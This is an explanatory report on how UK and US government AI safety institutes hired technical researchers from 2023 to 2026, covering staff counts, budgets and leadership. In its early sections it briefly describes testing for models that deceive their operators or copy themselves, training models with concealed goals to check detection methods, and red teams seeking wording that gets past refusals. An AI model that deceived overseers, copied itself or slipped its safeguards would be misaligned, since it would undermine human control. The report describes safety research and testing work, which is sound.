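# How Government AI Safety Institutes Hired Technical Researchers from 2023

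## What government AI safety institutes are and whom they hire

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union had an institute or an office with similar duties. Some of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

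The institutes employ policy advisers and administrators, but their work depends on researchers and engineers who can run experiments on AI models. In early 2023 most of these people worked for AI companies, a few small nonprofits and some university groups, and hardly any worked for governments. The institutes therefore had to recruit from a small pool. Their hiring may have enlarged that pool, or it may mainly have moved people between employers.

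### What the institutes do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the UK's new institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, universities and the public. Early tests were to cover the help a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's protections, and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Ministers and companies can choose whether to act on its findings.

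The UK's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, tests leading models before and after their release. Testing before release depends on developers' cooperation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) has voluntary agreements with companies to do this testing. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets government testers see capabilities that the models' refusals would otherwise hide. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

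The UK institute researches protections against the dangers of AI as well as the dangers themselves. Its staff study, for example, how well safeguards prevent misuse and how people could keep control of a system whose goals do not fully match theirs. The institute advises policymakers in the UK and in allied governments.

The American center, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a more commercial and strategic brief. It is industry's main federal contact for testing, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's newest name. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems and works against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome.

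### Evaluators, red teams and alignment researchers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where that could cause harm. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published one called RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech. An evaluator on a project like this has to find out how real users ask the question, test many models with those questions, and decide which answers count as disclosure.

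Other evaluations look more like clinical trials. In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, describe "human uplift" studies. In these studies, novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether the AI made them better at it. Designing such a study takes training in experiments on people, which many machine learning engineers lack. This helps explain why an AI institute would want a cognitive neuroscientist, Chris Summerfield of Oxford, as a research director.

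A red team is a group of staff who attack a system's protections to find their weaknesses. A typical task is to look for wording that gets a model to help with a cyber attack when it should refuse, so that the developer can fix the weakness. Ilott and Leung use the term a little more widely, to describe having experts on a particular threat work through a scenario in depth with a model. A red-teamer may therefore be a specialist in breaking AI safeguards, or a biologist or security expert who knows what dangerous help would look like.

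Empirical alignment research uses experiments on real models to find out whether AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to make them do so. For example, a researcher might train a model to conceal a goal, then test whether a detection method finds it. If the method misses a goal the researcher planted, there is little reason to rely on it when nobody knows whether a model has a concealed goal.

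The jobs of evaluator and alignment researcher overlap. For example, designing a good test of whether a model will deceive its operators is evaluation work, but it takes much the same knowledge as alignment research. This made recruiting harder, because governments that wanted evaluators were often competing for the same people as companies that wanted alignment researchers.

### Who employed these researchers in early 2023

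The companies that built the most capable models also did most of the testing. The three most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

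Besides the companies, a few nonprofits worked on AI safety. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before they released models. It tested for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly meant whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Redwood Research did experimental alignment work. The Center for AI Safety did its own research, provided computing infrastructure to other researchers, and advised policymakers.

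The rest were university groups: Yarin Gal's machine learning group at Oxford, David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

Researchers were already moving between these employers before any government tried to recruit them. Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before co-founding the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. Heidy Khlaaf had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and by September 2023 was working on AI at Trail of Bits, a security firm. An institute that hired from a nonprofit could well be hiring someone a company had trained.

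Governments had almost no researchers in frontier AI, the field of the most capable general-purpose models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the UK institute's predecessor, reported in its first progress report that its parent department, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants, employed only one in June 2023.

In its second progress report, of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called persuading leading researchers to join government its hardest challenge, partly because pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The leading AI organisations also offered prestige, the chance to learn from colleagues and far more computing power. A researcher who wanted to experiment on frontier models had little reason to join a ministry that had neither the models nor the computers to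 run them. The taskforce tried to get both, through companies' promises of access to their models and a new supercomputer at Bristol.

The career choices of new graduates fit this account. Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that 0.7% of new AI PhDs entered government. It found that industry's share rose from 40.9% in 2011, about the same as universities' share, to 65.4% in 2021, when universities took 28.2%. These figures cover every speciality within AI, so they don't show how many safety researchers there were to recruit.

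Governments still had reasons to want technical researchers on their own staff. Tests that involve national security require secret knowledge, which officials cannot simply hand to a company or charity. The taskforce also argued that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

### Founding and renaming, 2023 to 2026

The UK body has had four names, three of them in its first year. It began in April 2023 as the Foundational Model Taskforce, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, only its research side moved across. The teams that looked for uses of AI in public services, or worked on the UK's AI capabilities in general, stayed in the department, so staff counts for the taskforce and the institute are not quite comparable. The institute became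 the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with what it called a "more focused remit" in its review of that year.

The US institute was set up under the Biden administration, in 2024 according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as US CAISI (the "US" distinguishes it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials). A third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was in use by October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared. The likely cause is a late-September executive order that, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST still lists some of the center's work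 under the older initials.

Other governments followed, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) brought together ten members. Its mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so membership does not show that a country has a separate institute with its own laboratory and research staff. The network also dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025.

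| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK government announces its AI taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 7 September 2023 | Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | Taskforce becomes the UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute and its industry consortium begin at NIST | FedScoop |
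| April 2024 | UK and US institutes agree to build compatible testing capacity | Ilott and Leung |
| 21 May 2024 | Governments issue a statement of intent on AI safety science at the Seoul summit | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| 21 November 2024 | International Network starts in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
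| 14 February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Ilott and Leung |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST |
| December 2025 | Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | UK government |
| By 12 October 2026 | US center becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CNA |

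The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in mid-2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions work by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Australia had an AI Safety Institute by May 2026.

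### Why headcounts are hard to compare

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that it had "onboarded over 30 technical researchers". At about the same time, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute had "just over 30 London staff". Both can be true only if almost nobody in the London office worked on policy, operations or management. More likely, the magazine mistook the number of researchers for the total number of staff.

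Such mix-ups are easy to make because institutes tend to publish the number of technical staff but not the total. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute claimed more than 100 technical staff and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without giving their size. It is also unclear who counts as technical. A software engineer surely does, but institutes may differ on whether to include a biosecurity expert on a red team or a psychologist who runs uplift studies.

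A count of people "onboarded" includes everyone who has joined, so it equals the current number of staff only if nobody has left.

The earliest British figures give the combined experience of the taskforce's research team, not its headcount. Hogarth (2023) reported that the team had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI in October 2023. That total could mean fifteen people with ten years each or fifty people with three.

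Part-time work also makes staff harder to count. Gal kept his post at Oxford when he became the taskforce's research director, and Summerfield still leads a laboratory there. A list of names counts each of them the same as a full-time engineer at the institute, but a count of full-time equivalents would not.

Some of the people who do an institute's work are not its employees. Some are secondees, who work temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the UK taskforce on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit they had founded. Someone counting the field's workforce could easily count a secondee twice or not at all. Contractors and partner organisations are even harder to classify. The UK taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, including ARC Evals and Redwood Research, and it described the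 publications of "our research team and partners" together. US CAISI can draw on evaluators from other federal agencies through a joint group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

The two best-known institutes have very different budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But the UK institute, which reports £66 million a year, also funds outside researchers, so it may not have eight times as many staff.

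## How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce hired its first researchers in 2023

When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in its parent department. He had paused a PhD in April to join after Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, recruited him. He was Senior Policy Adviser to Donelan, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biographical page *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, so the government began with almost nobody whose job was to test AI models.

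In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, Hogarth wrote, "We need more Nitarshans!", referring to Nitarshan Rajkumar. By February 2024 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and claimed 23 technical researchers. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

### The call for applicants

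The government announced on 18 June 2023 that Ian Hogarth would lead the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies. In April he had written a widely read *Financial Times* article about the danger of "God-like" AI. He took no salary. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT) or safety tools for them, according to the press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

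Recruitment started on Twitter, where Hogarth asked any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who wanted to help the government to get in touch, and mentioned that he had £100 million to spend. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers read, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. The post linked to the application, a Google form. By early September "hundreds" had applied, according to a government announcement reprinted by Security on Screen.

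Hogarth described the taskforce as a start-up inside government. It was modelled on the unit that bought the UK's Covid-19 vaccines, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). It still had to follow the department's normal rules, including Treasury controls on spending, checks for conflicts of interest, and restrictions on the jobs people could take after leaving.

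The conflict checks were an obstacle, because people who know frontier AI well have usually worked for AI companies or own shares in them. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that anybody without a conflict would have nothing to do with AI, and repeated a claim that the people who truly understood the field would fit into "one train carriage". Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, told the same hearing that the department had built a team to handle conflicts for the taskforce alone, so that recruits could start quickly. She had gone through every line of Hogarth's portfolio with him.

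Hogarth also needed someone who knew how Whitehall worked. Oliver Ilott became the taskforce's director after running the Prime Minister's domestic private office in Downing Street. Hogarth praised his record of recruiting good teams. Ilott's civil servants worked alongside the researchers and heavily outnumbered them across the department. Munby counted around 120 people in dedicated AI teams that December, most of whom must have been in policy or other non-research work.

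### What made hiring hard, and what the taskforce offered

Hogarth gave differing accounts of how hard it was to hire. In TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (September 2023), he denied that the budget or competition from big technology companies had been a barrier. He said researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service, and many had taken "a real pay cut". But in the taskforce's first report, published the same day as the updated profile, he called his recruits "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". By the end of October he was calling the recruitment of leading researchers his hardest challenge.

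The two accounts are compatible if they concern different people. Hundreds of people applied, but the taskforce was short of well-known researchers, whom companies were paying up to several million dollars a year. Hogarth later recalled that in July 2023 a possible recruit told him and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who was leading a safety team at Google DeepMind at the time.

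The taskforce could not match the pay, so Hogarth pitched the job on its purpose, telling recruits they would form the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he learned that AI researchers outside government, whom he had never met, were telling their friends to join.

The other attractions were access to companies' models and computing power. Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce was putting its researchers "on a similar footing" to safety researchers at technology companies. Much of this had been promised but not yet delivered when the first recruits arrived.

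In June 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. With the weights, researchers could have studied a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface.

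According to TIME, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. These terms were good enough for much evaluation work, but the testers still could not do everything a safety researcher inside one of the companies could. Irving told TIME in 2025 that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could probably be done only at the companies.

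Computing power also took time to arrange. The first recruits relied on infrastructure that the taskforce arranged with Downing Street's data science team. The supercomputer at Bristol was a stronger selling point, but in December 2023 Donelan did not expect it to be in use until the following summer, so a researcher who joined in September would have had to wait most of a year for it.

The Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November was a more immediate attraction. Hogarth appealed for applicants in his first report, eight weeks before the summit opened. The team was to give delegates ten-minute demonstrations on misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Few research jobs offered a new employee an audience of ministers within two months. The deadline must also have favoured people who could start at once, and several of the early arrangements did not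 require people to leave their jobs.

### Four ways into the taskforce

Most of the team seems to have come through ordinary recruitment. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that by September some of its researchers had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which already studied AI safety. At least some of the first hires were therefore already safety researchers, and hiring them into government did not increase the number of people in the field.

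The taskforce continued advertising through the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two vacancies the taskforce had posted on LinkedIn. The senior research engineer needed excellent knowledge of how to train, adapt, prompt or evaluate the latest machine learning systems. The senior software engineer needed substantial experience of building secure, scalable systems, and would build tools for the team when it could not buy suitable ones. The software job did not require a background in AI safety or AI research.

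Professors could join the taskforce while keeping their university posts. Yarin Gal, a tutorial fellow in computer science at Christ Church, Oxford, did so when he became its first research director. This suited the taskforce, which had to put together a research programme in a few weeks. Gal's reputation might attract younger researchers, and he did not have to risk his career on an organisation with an uncertain future. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced only in late October that the taskforce would become a longer-term institute. The taskforce, however, had to share its research director with Oxford.

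Others came for a short time. David Krueger of Cambridge was to help plan the research programme in the run-up to the summit. The government called this a "consultative role" in its announcement, carried by Security on Screen. His position may have grown later, because on 1 November he introduced himself as "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce" in an article for ai@cam (2023), Cambridge University's AI initiative.

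The fourth route was secondment, which brought in Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, to help develop tests of AI's effects on society. The project was also one of the taskforce's partners. Hogarth did not say how long the two would stay. Secondment brings in expertise fast, but the taskforce has to hire or borrow someone else when the seconded person goes back.

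### Leaders who came and went

Hogarth announced his best-known recruits one or two at a time in the progress reports. In October 2023 he announced Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She had focused on regulation, international agreements and companies' safety procedures, so she was more a governance expert than an experimental researcher. The AI Security Institute now lists her as its vice-chair.

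Chowdhury was an expert in the social harms of AI. She had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and accountability, and in 2023 she ran a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference where visitors tried to make AI models misbehave. She was to work on the taskforce's evaluations of social harms and on its safety infrastructure. She was still chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded.

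She had left by early February 2024. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) wrote that they had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects, but he gave no other reasons. He also wrote that he had announced her as a research director, although the October report had not given her that title.

Krueger left at about the same time, after what Hogarth called "a brilliant six months", to return to academic work and public advocacy on AI safety. The taskforce had first asked him to help only until the summit, and he stayed for some weeks or months longer. He later moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in the same city, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair.

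Both of them had kept a base outside government, which made it easy to leave. That alone does not explain why people left, because Chris Summerfield also kept his Oxford laboratory when he joined, and he is still a research director at the institute.

Hogarth announced the appointments of Summerfield and Irving in the third report. Summerfield, who had worked with DeepMind in its early days, would lead research on AI's effects on society, the field in which Chowdhury had worked. Irving was the recruit the taskforce had supposedly been unable to get. He had spent eight years in machine learning, at Google Brain, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. He was best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue against each other and a person judges. The hope is that the judge will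 spot a false claim more easily when a capable opponent is trying to expose it.

Hogarth used Irving's name to recruit researchers before Irving had started work at the institute. In the report, he told readers who would love to work with "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin" that they should apply. This was a response to a problem he had admitted in October, that prestige and the chance to learn drew researchers to the companies. Irving accepted the job in December 2023 but officially started only in April 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. On the day of the announcement, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) still described him as working at DeepMind.

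In February 2024, the institute had three research directors. Gal and Summerfield both had posts at Oxford, and Irving would not officially start for another two months. Leung was the only one of the institute's most prominent hires from industry who had certainly been working there for some time.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth judged his team's growth by the total number of years its members had worked in frontier AI. In the first report, he suggested this total as a measure of "state capacity", the government's ability to do frontier AI work itself. By the third report, it was the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

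| Date | Total years of experience | Number of researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| January 2024 | 168 | 23 (given on 5 February) | Hogarth |

The total rose by about 100 years in the eight weeks before the summit, but by only 18 in the three months after it. Hogarth wrote that the institute had spent that later period consolidating the team, which is consistent with the slowdown.

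If all 168 years of experience belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about 7.3 years each, which would make them a fairly senior team for such a young field. But the progress reports do not specify whose years were counted. The January total may or may not include Leung's years in AI governance, or the experience of Irving, who had accepted his job but not started it. If it includes Irving's eight years in machine learning, everyone else accounted for only ten of the 18 years added since October.

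It is also unclear what work counted as experience. Rajkumar's three years probably included some of his time as a graduate student, because he did AI research at Mila and then began a PhD before joining the department. If the taskforce applied the same rule to everyone, someone who had just finished a PhD could have counted four or five years of graduate work as experience without having held a job.

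In an undated parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the department reported that it had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce had that name only from 7 September until it became an institute in November, so the answer probably dates from those weeks. If the 14 people were the whole team at the end of October, the October figure works out to an average of 10.7 years of experience each. If the answer dates from early September, when the total was just over 50 years, the average was nearer 3.6. The higher average would mean a team of experienced scientists, and the lower one a team mostly of people early in their careers.

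The later total does not show which is right. If the team grew from 14 people with 150 years of experience to 23 people with 168, the nine extra researchers would have added an average of two years each. They could all have been beginners, but it is just as possible that more experienced people joined while the total lost Krueger's and Chowdhury's years. Time alone would also have raised the total, because 20 researchers who stay for three months gain five years between them.

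The total has more basic faults as a measure of what the government could do. It favours senior people, since hiring one professor with 15 years in the field raises it as much as hiring five engineers with three years each, even though the engineers could probably run more tests. A professor who works part-time for the institute presumably still adds all his years of experience. A biologist who can recognise dangerous laboratory advice adds nothing if she has never worked in AI, although the institute needed such people to test models for biological risks.

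The taskforce still had reasons to report its researchers' total years of experience in 2023. Companies could easily dismiss a government team of recent graduates, and a headcount alone would not have shown whether the taskforce was hiring people the companies would take seriously. The total would have been informative if published alongside the number of researchers, their working hours and their specialities, but until February 2024 the progress reports gave it without a headcount.

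The February headcount is also unclear. Hogarth wrote in his report that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. According to the summary on the institute's website, AISI's *Third progress report*, the institute had recruited "23 new researchers" since October. If those 23 were in addition to the researchers already there in the autumn, the total would be about 37, assuming nobody had left.

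The lower figure is much more likely. Twenty-three new hires could hardly have added only 18 years of experience in total unless several senior people had left. The institute also claimed only "over 30" technical researchers three months later, in May 2024, which would be odd if it had already hired 37. Whoever wrote the web summary probably mistook a running total for the number of new hires. Hogarth's target therefore meant more than doubling the research team in the remaining eleven months of 2024.

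## How the UK institute grew to over 100 technical staff by 2026

The UK institute grew from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by the summer of 2026. It published hardly any figures for the period between, so it is unclear whether it met its target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024, or when it passed 100. Its budget is better documented, although press reports do not always make clear which years the sums cover.

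### Headcount from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Ian Hogarth set a target of 50 technical researchers by the end of December. By 20 May, when he wrote the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the institute had more than 30. It had been adding about two a month and needed to add nearly three a month to meet the target. Hogarth called the team one of the largest of its kind in the world. A week later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised it as "impressive and growing", according to Research Professional News.

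Neither of the institute's next two annual reviews contains a headcount. Ilott and Leung published the first in November 2024, weeks before the deadline, and ended it with "we're hiring". In the second, *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the team had grown that year but didn't say by how much. The missing numbers are slight evidence that the institute fell short, because it had published its earlier counts. But Labour had won power by then, and the institute had little reason to report on a target it had set under the previous government.

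By 30 July 2026 the AI Security Institute was claiming "over 100 technical staff" on its website and describing itself as "scaling quickly". It may have passed that number months earlier. In May, The Indian Express carried a *New York Times* article that put the institute at "roughly 100 employees", though that figure covers all staff.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
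| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers onboarded | Hogarth |
| 5 February 2024 | 50 to 60 | Target for the end of 2024 | Hogarth |
| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers onboarded | AI Security Institute |
| November 2024 | Not given | | Ilott and Leung |
| December 2025 | Not given | | Beaumont |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | All employees | The Indian Express |
| 30 July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
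| 22 November 2026 | 100+ | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |

The institute probably came close to its 2024 target and may well have met it. If the team had 30 people in May 2024 and grew steadily to 100 by the end of July 2026, it would have added 2.7 people a month and finished 2024 with about 50, the bottom of the target range. If it reached 100 by the end of 2025 instead, it would have finished 2024 with about 57. These rough estimates assume steady growth, but hiring could easily have slowed around the 2024 election and sped up afterwards.

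The institute's output doesn't help fill the gap. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, so it tested roughly as many in its second year as in its first, even though Beaumont reported that the team was growing. The additional staff may have tested each model more deeply, or worked on safeguards and other research that the model count doesn't include.

The figures for 2026 conflict. If the institute had about 100 employees in total in May, some of them must have worked on policy, operations and strategy. If those were a fifth of the total, the institute would have had to hire more than 20 technical staff in about two months to pass 100 by the end of July, several times its average pace since 2024. The newspaper more likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total, as Computer Weekly seems to have done two years earlier.

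A notice from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) supports this. It named Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal at the institute, as CAIF's first chief executive, and said the institute's staff grew "from dozens to hundreds" during her two years there. Taken literally, "hundreds" means at least 200 people. CAIF had some reason to choose the grander word when introducing its new chief executive, and the number might include secondees or contractors. Still, "hundreds" would be an odd description of 100 employees, so the total was probably well above 100 by the middle of 2026, though how far above is a guess.

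The institute's latest figure, "100+", may also be out of date. On 22 November 2026 its website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government had broken up in July, although someone had updated the list of leaders on the same page. "100+" could also mean 101 people or 180, so it cannot show whether the team grew or shrank during the autumn.

### The money that paid for the growth

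The institute's initial funding was the taskforce's £100 million. In January 2025, TIME still reported that figure as the institute's funding and calculated that its budget was around ten times that of its American counterpart. That comparison is unreliable because part of the taskforce never became part of the institute, and the £100 million wasn't necessarily its annual budget.

In its Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government gave the institute another £240 million. The money was part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, later wrote that the institute "got" £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. Both numbers match official documents, but a reader could easily conclude that the institute received the whole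 £240 million in one year, or that it gets £66 million a year in addition.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the yearly amounts in its research and development plans. The institute was to receive £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The £240 million total covers only those four years.

In 2025 the department planned to cut the AI Security Institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and keep it there for three more years, so it would buy less each year as prices and salaries rose. In November 2026 the institute was still advertising "£66m in funding per financial year" to potential applicants.

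The *New York Times* figure of £360 million in government money, in the article that The Indian Express carried, is harder to explain. The planned amounts from 2025/26 to 2029/30 come to £306 million, which leaves £54 million for everything before April 2025. That would make sense if about half of the original £100 million went to the parts of the taskforce that stayed in the department, or if the newspaper calculated the total differently.

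The government changed the plan in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed that the sum was in the Budget. (Adding it to the £240 million happens to give £360 million, but the *New York Times* had printed that figure five months earlier.)

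The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although in the same announcement it promised another body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over the next three years". If the £120 million also covered three years, it would add £40 million a year to the AI Security Institute's budget, raising it by two thirds to £100 million. The Treasury did not set aside a specific share of the money for hiring.

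Money was probably not the main limit on recruitment before then. Apart from senior leaders, staff could earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express. A hundred technical staff on that salary would cost £14.5 million, or about a quarter of a £60 million budget, and many must earn less. Employer's taxes and pensions would raise the share to perhaps a third. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants, but the institute could presumably have moved some of it into salaries if enough suitable people had been willing to come. The institute also gets some of its computing from outside its budget, through priority access to national supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

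### The San Francisco office

On 20 May 2024, the day of its fourth progress report, the institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. It said it wanted to hire more "top talent", work closely with the US institute, and have more contact with AI researchers outside government. The office was to open that summer, and the institute planned to start by hiring a research director and a team of technical staff. Computer Weekly pointed out that the institute did not specify the roles or how many people it wanted.

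The office made sense for recruitment because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and their employees could have joined the British government without moving to another continent. Hogarth told readers they would "soon be able to work for the UK AI Safety Institute in Silicon Valley". The office would also have made it easier for British testers to deal with the companies whose models they wanted to test.

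The argument that a San Francisco office would help the UK institute work with the US institute was weaker. The US institute's offices were in Maryland and Colorado, according to TIME, so a British researcher in San Francisco would still have had to fly to see American colleagues. By January 2025, Donald Trump's election had also put the US institute's future in doubt, so the British office might have had no partner.

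There is little sign that the San Francisco office became an important source of recruits. Rishi Sunak's government lost the general election within two months of announcing it. In their review that November, Ilott and Leung described several joint tests with the US institute but did not mention San Francisco, and neither did Beaumont a year later. In October 2026 every job on the institute's recruitment page was in London. A few people may have worked in San Francisco for a time, or may still work there, but an office that mattered for recruitment would probably have appeared in one of the annual reviews or had a vacancy of its own.

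The institute found other ways to recruit abroad. In May 2024 the UK and Canada agreed to create secondment routes between their institutes, according to the AI Security Institute. Some Americans moved to London, including Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who studied at Harvard. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, and by May 2026 he was leading a red team at the institute.

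### A new government, a new name and new directors

The institute had been Sunak's project, so his defeat in the summer of 2024 could have ended it. Shortly before the election, the MPs who had praised its staff asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit the people it needed. Labour kept the institute and planned to put it on a statutory footing, with its role defined by an Act of Parliament. Ilott and Leung called the statutory footing critical to the institute's power and independence.

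A statutory footing would probably also have helped recruitment. Researchers who give up well-paid jobs want some assurance that their new employer will still exist in three years, and ministers find it harder to close or reorganise a body set up by law. In January 2025 TIME suggested that stability might be the institute's "unique selling point", now that American politics had become so unpredictable for researchers. The Spending Review money, which ran to 2030, made the promise of stability more believable, but the government soon showed that it could easily move the institute around.

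The change of name in February 2025 affected which researchers the institute wanted. The minister responsible explained the decision in a letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*. The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which the department would handle through other programmes. Its 2023 plans had included tests for bias.

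After the change, specialists in algorithmic discrimination had much less reason to apply, while experts in cyber attacks or biological weapons had at least as much reason as before. The institute still had work for alignment researchers, since alignment and control remained research areas. It also continued to study AI's effects on people, but mainly on their beliefs and independence, under the heading "human influence".

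The new name may have changed the number of applicants. Some AI safety researchers may have disliked working for a body with "security" in its name, and some people with a background in intelligence or defence may have liked it. The technical staff at least tripled between May 2024 and July 2026, so the name can't have hurt hiring much overall. But that growth had begun before the renaming, and the money was already in place, so it does not show that the new name helped.

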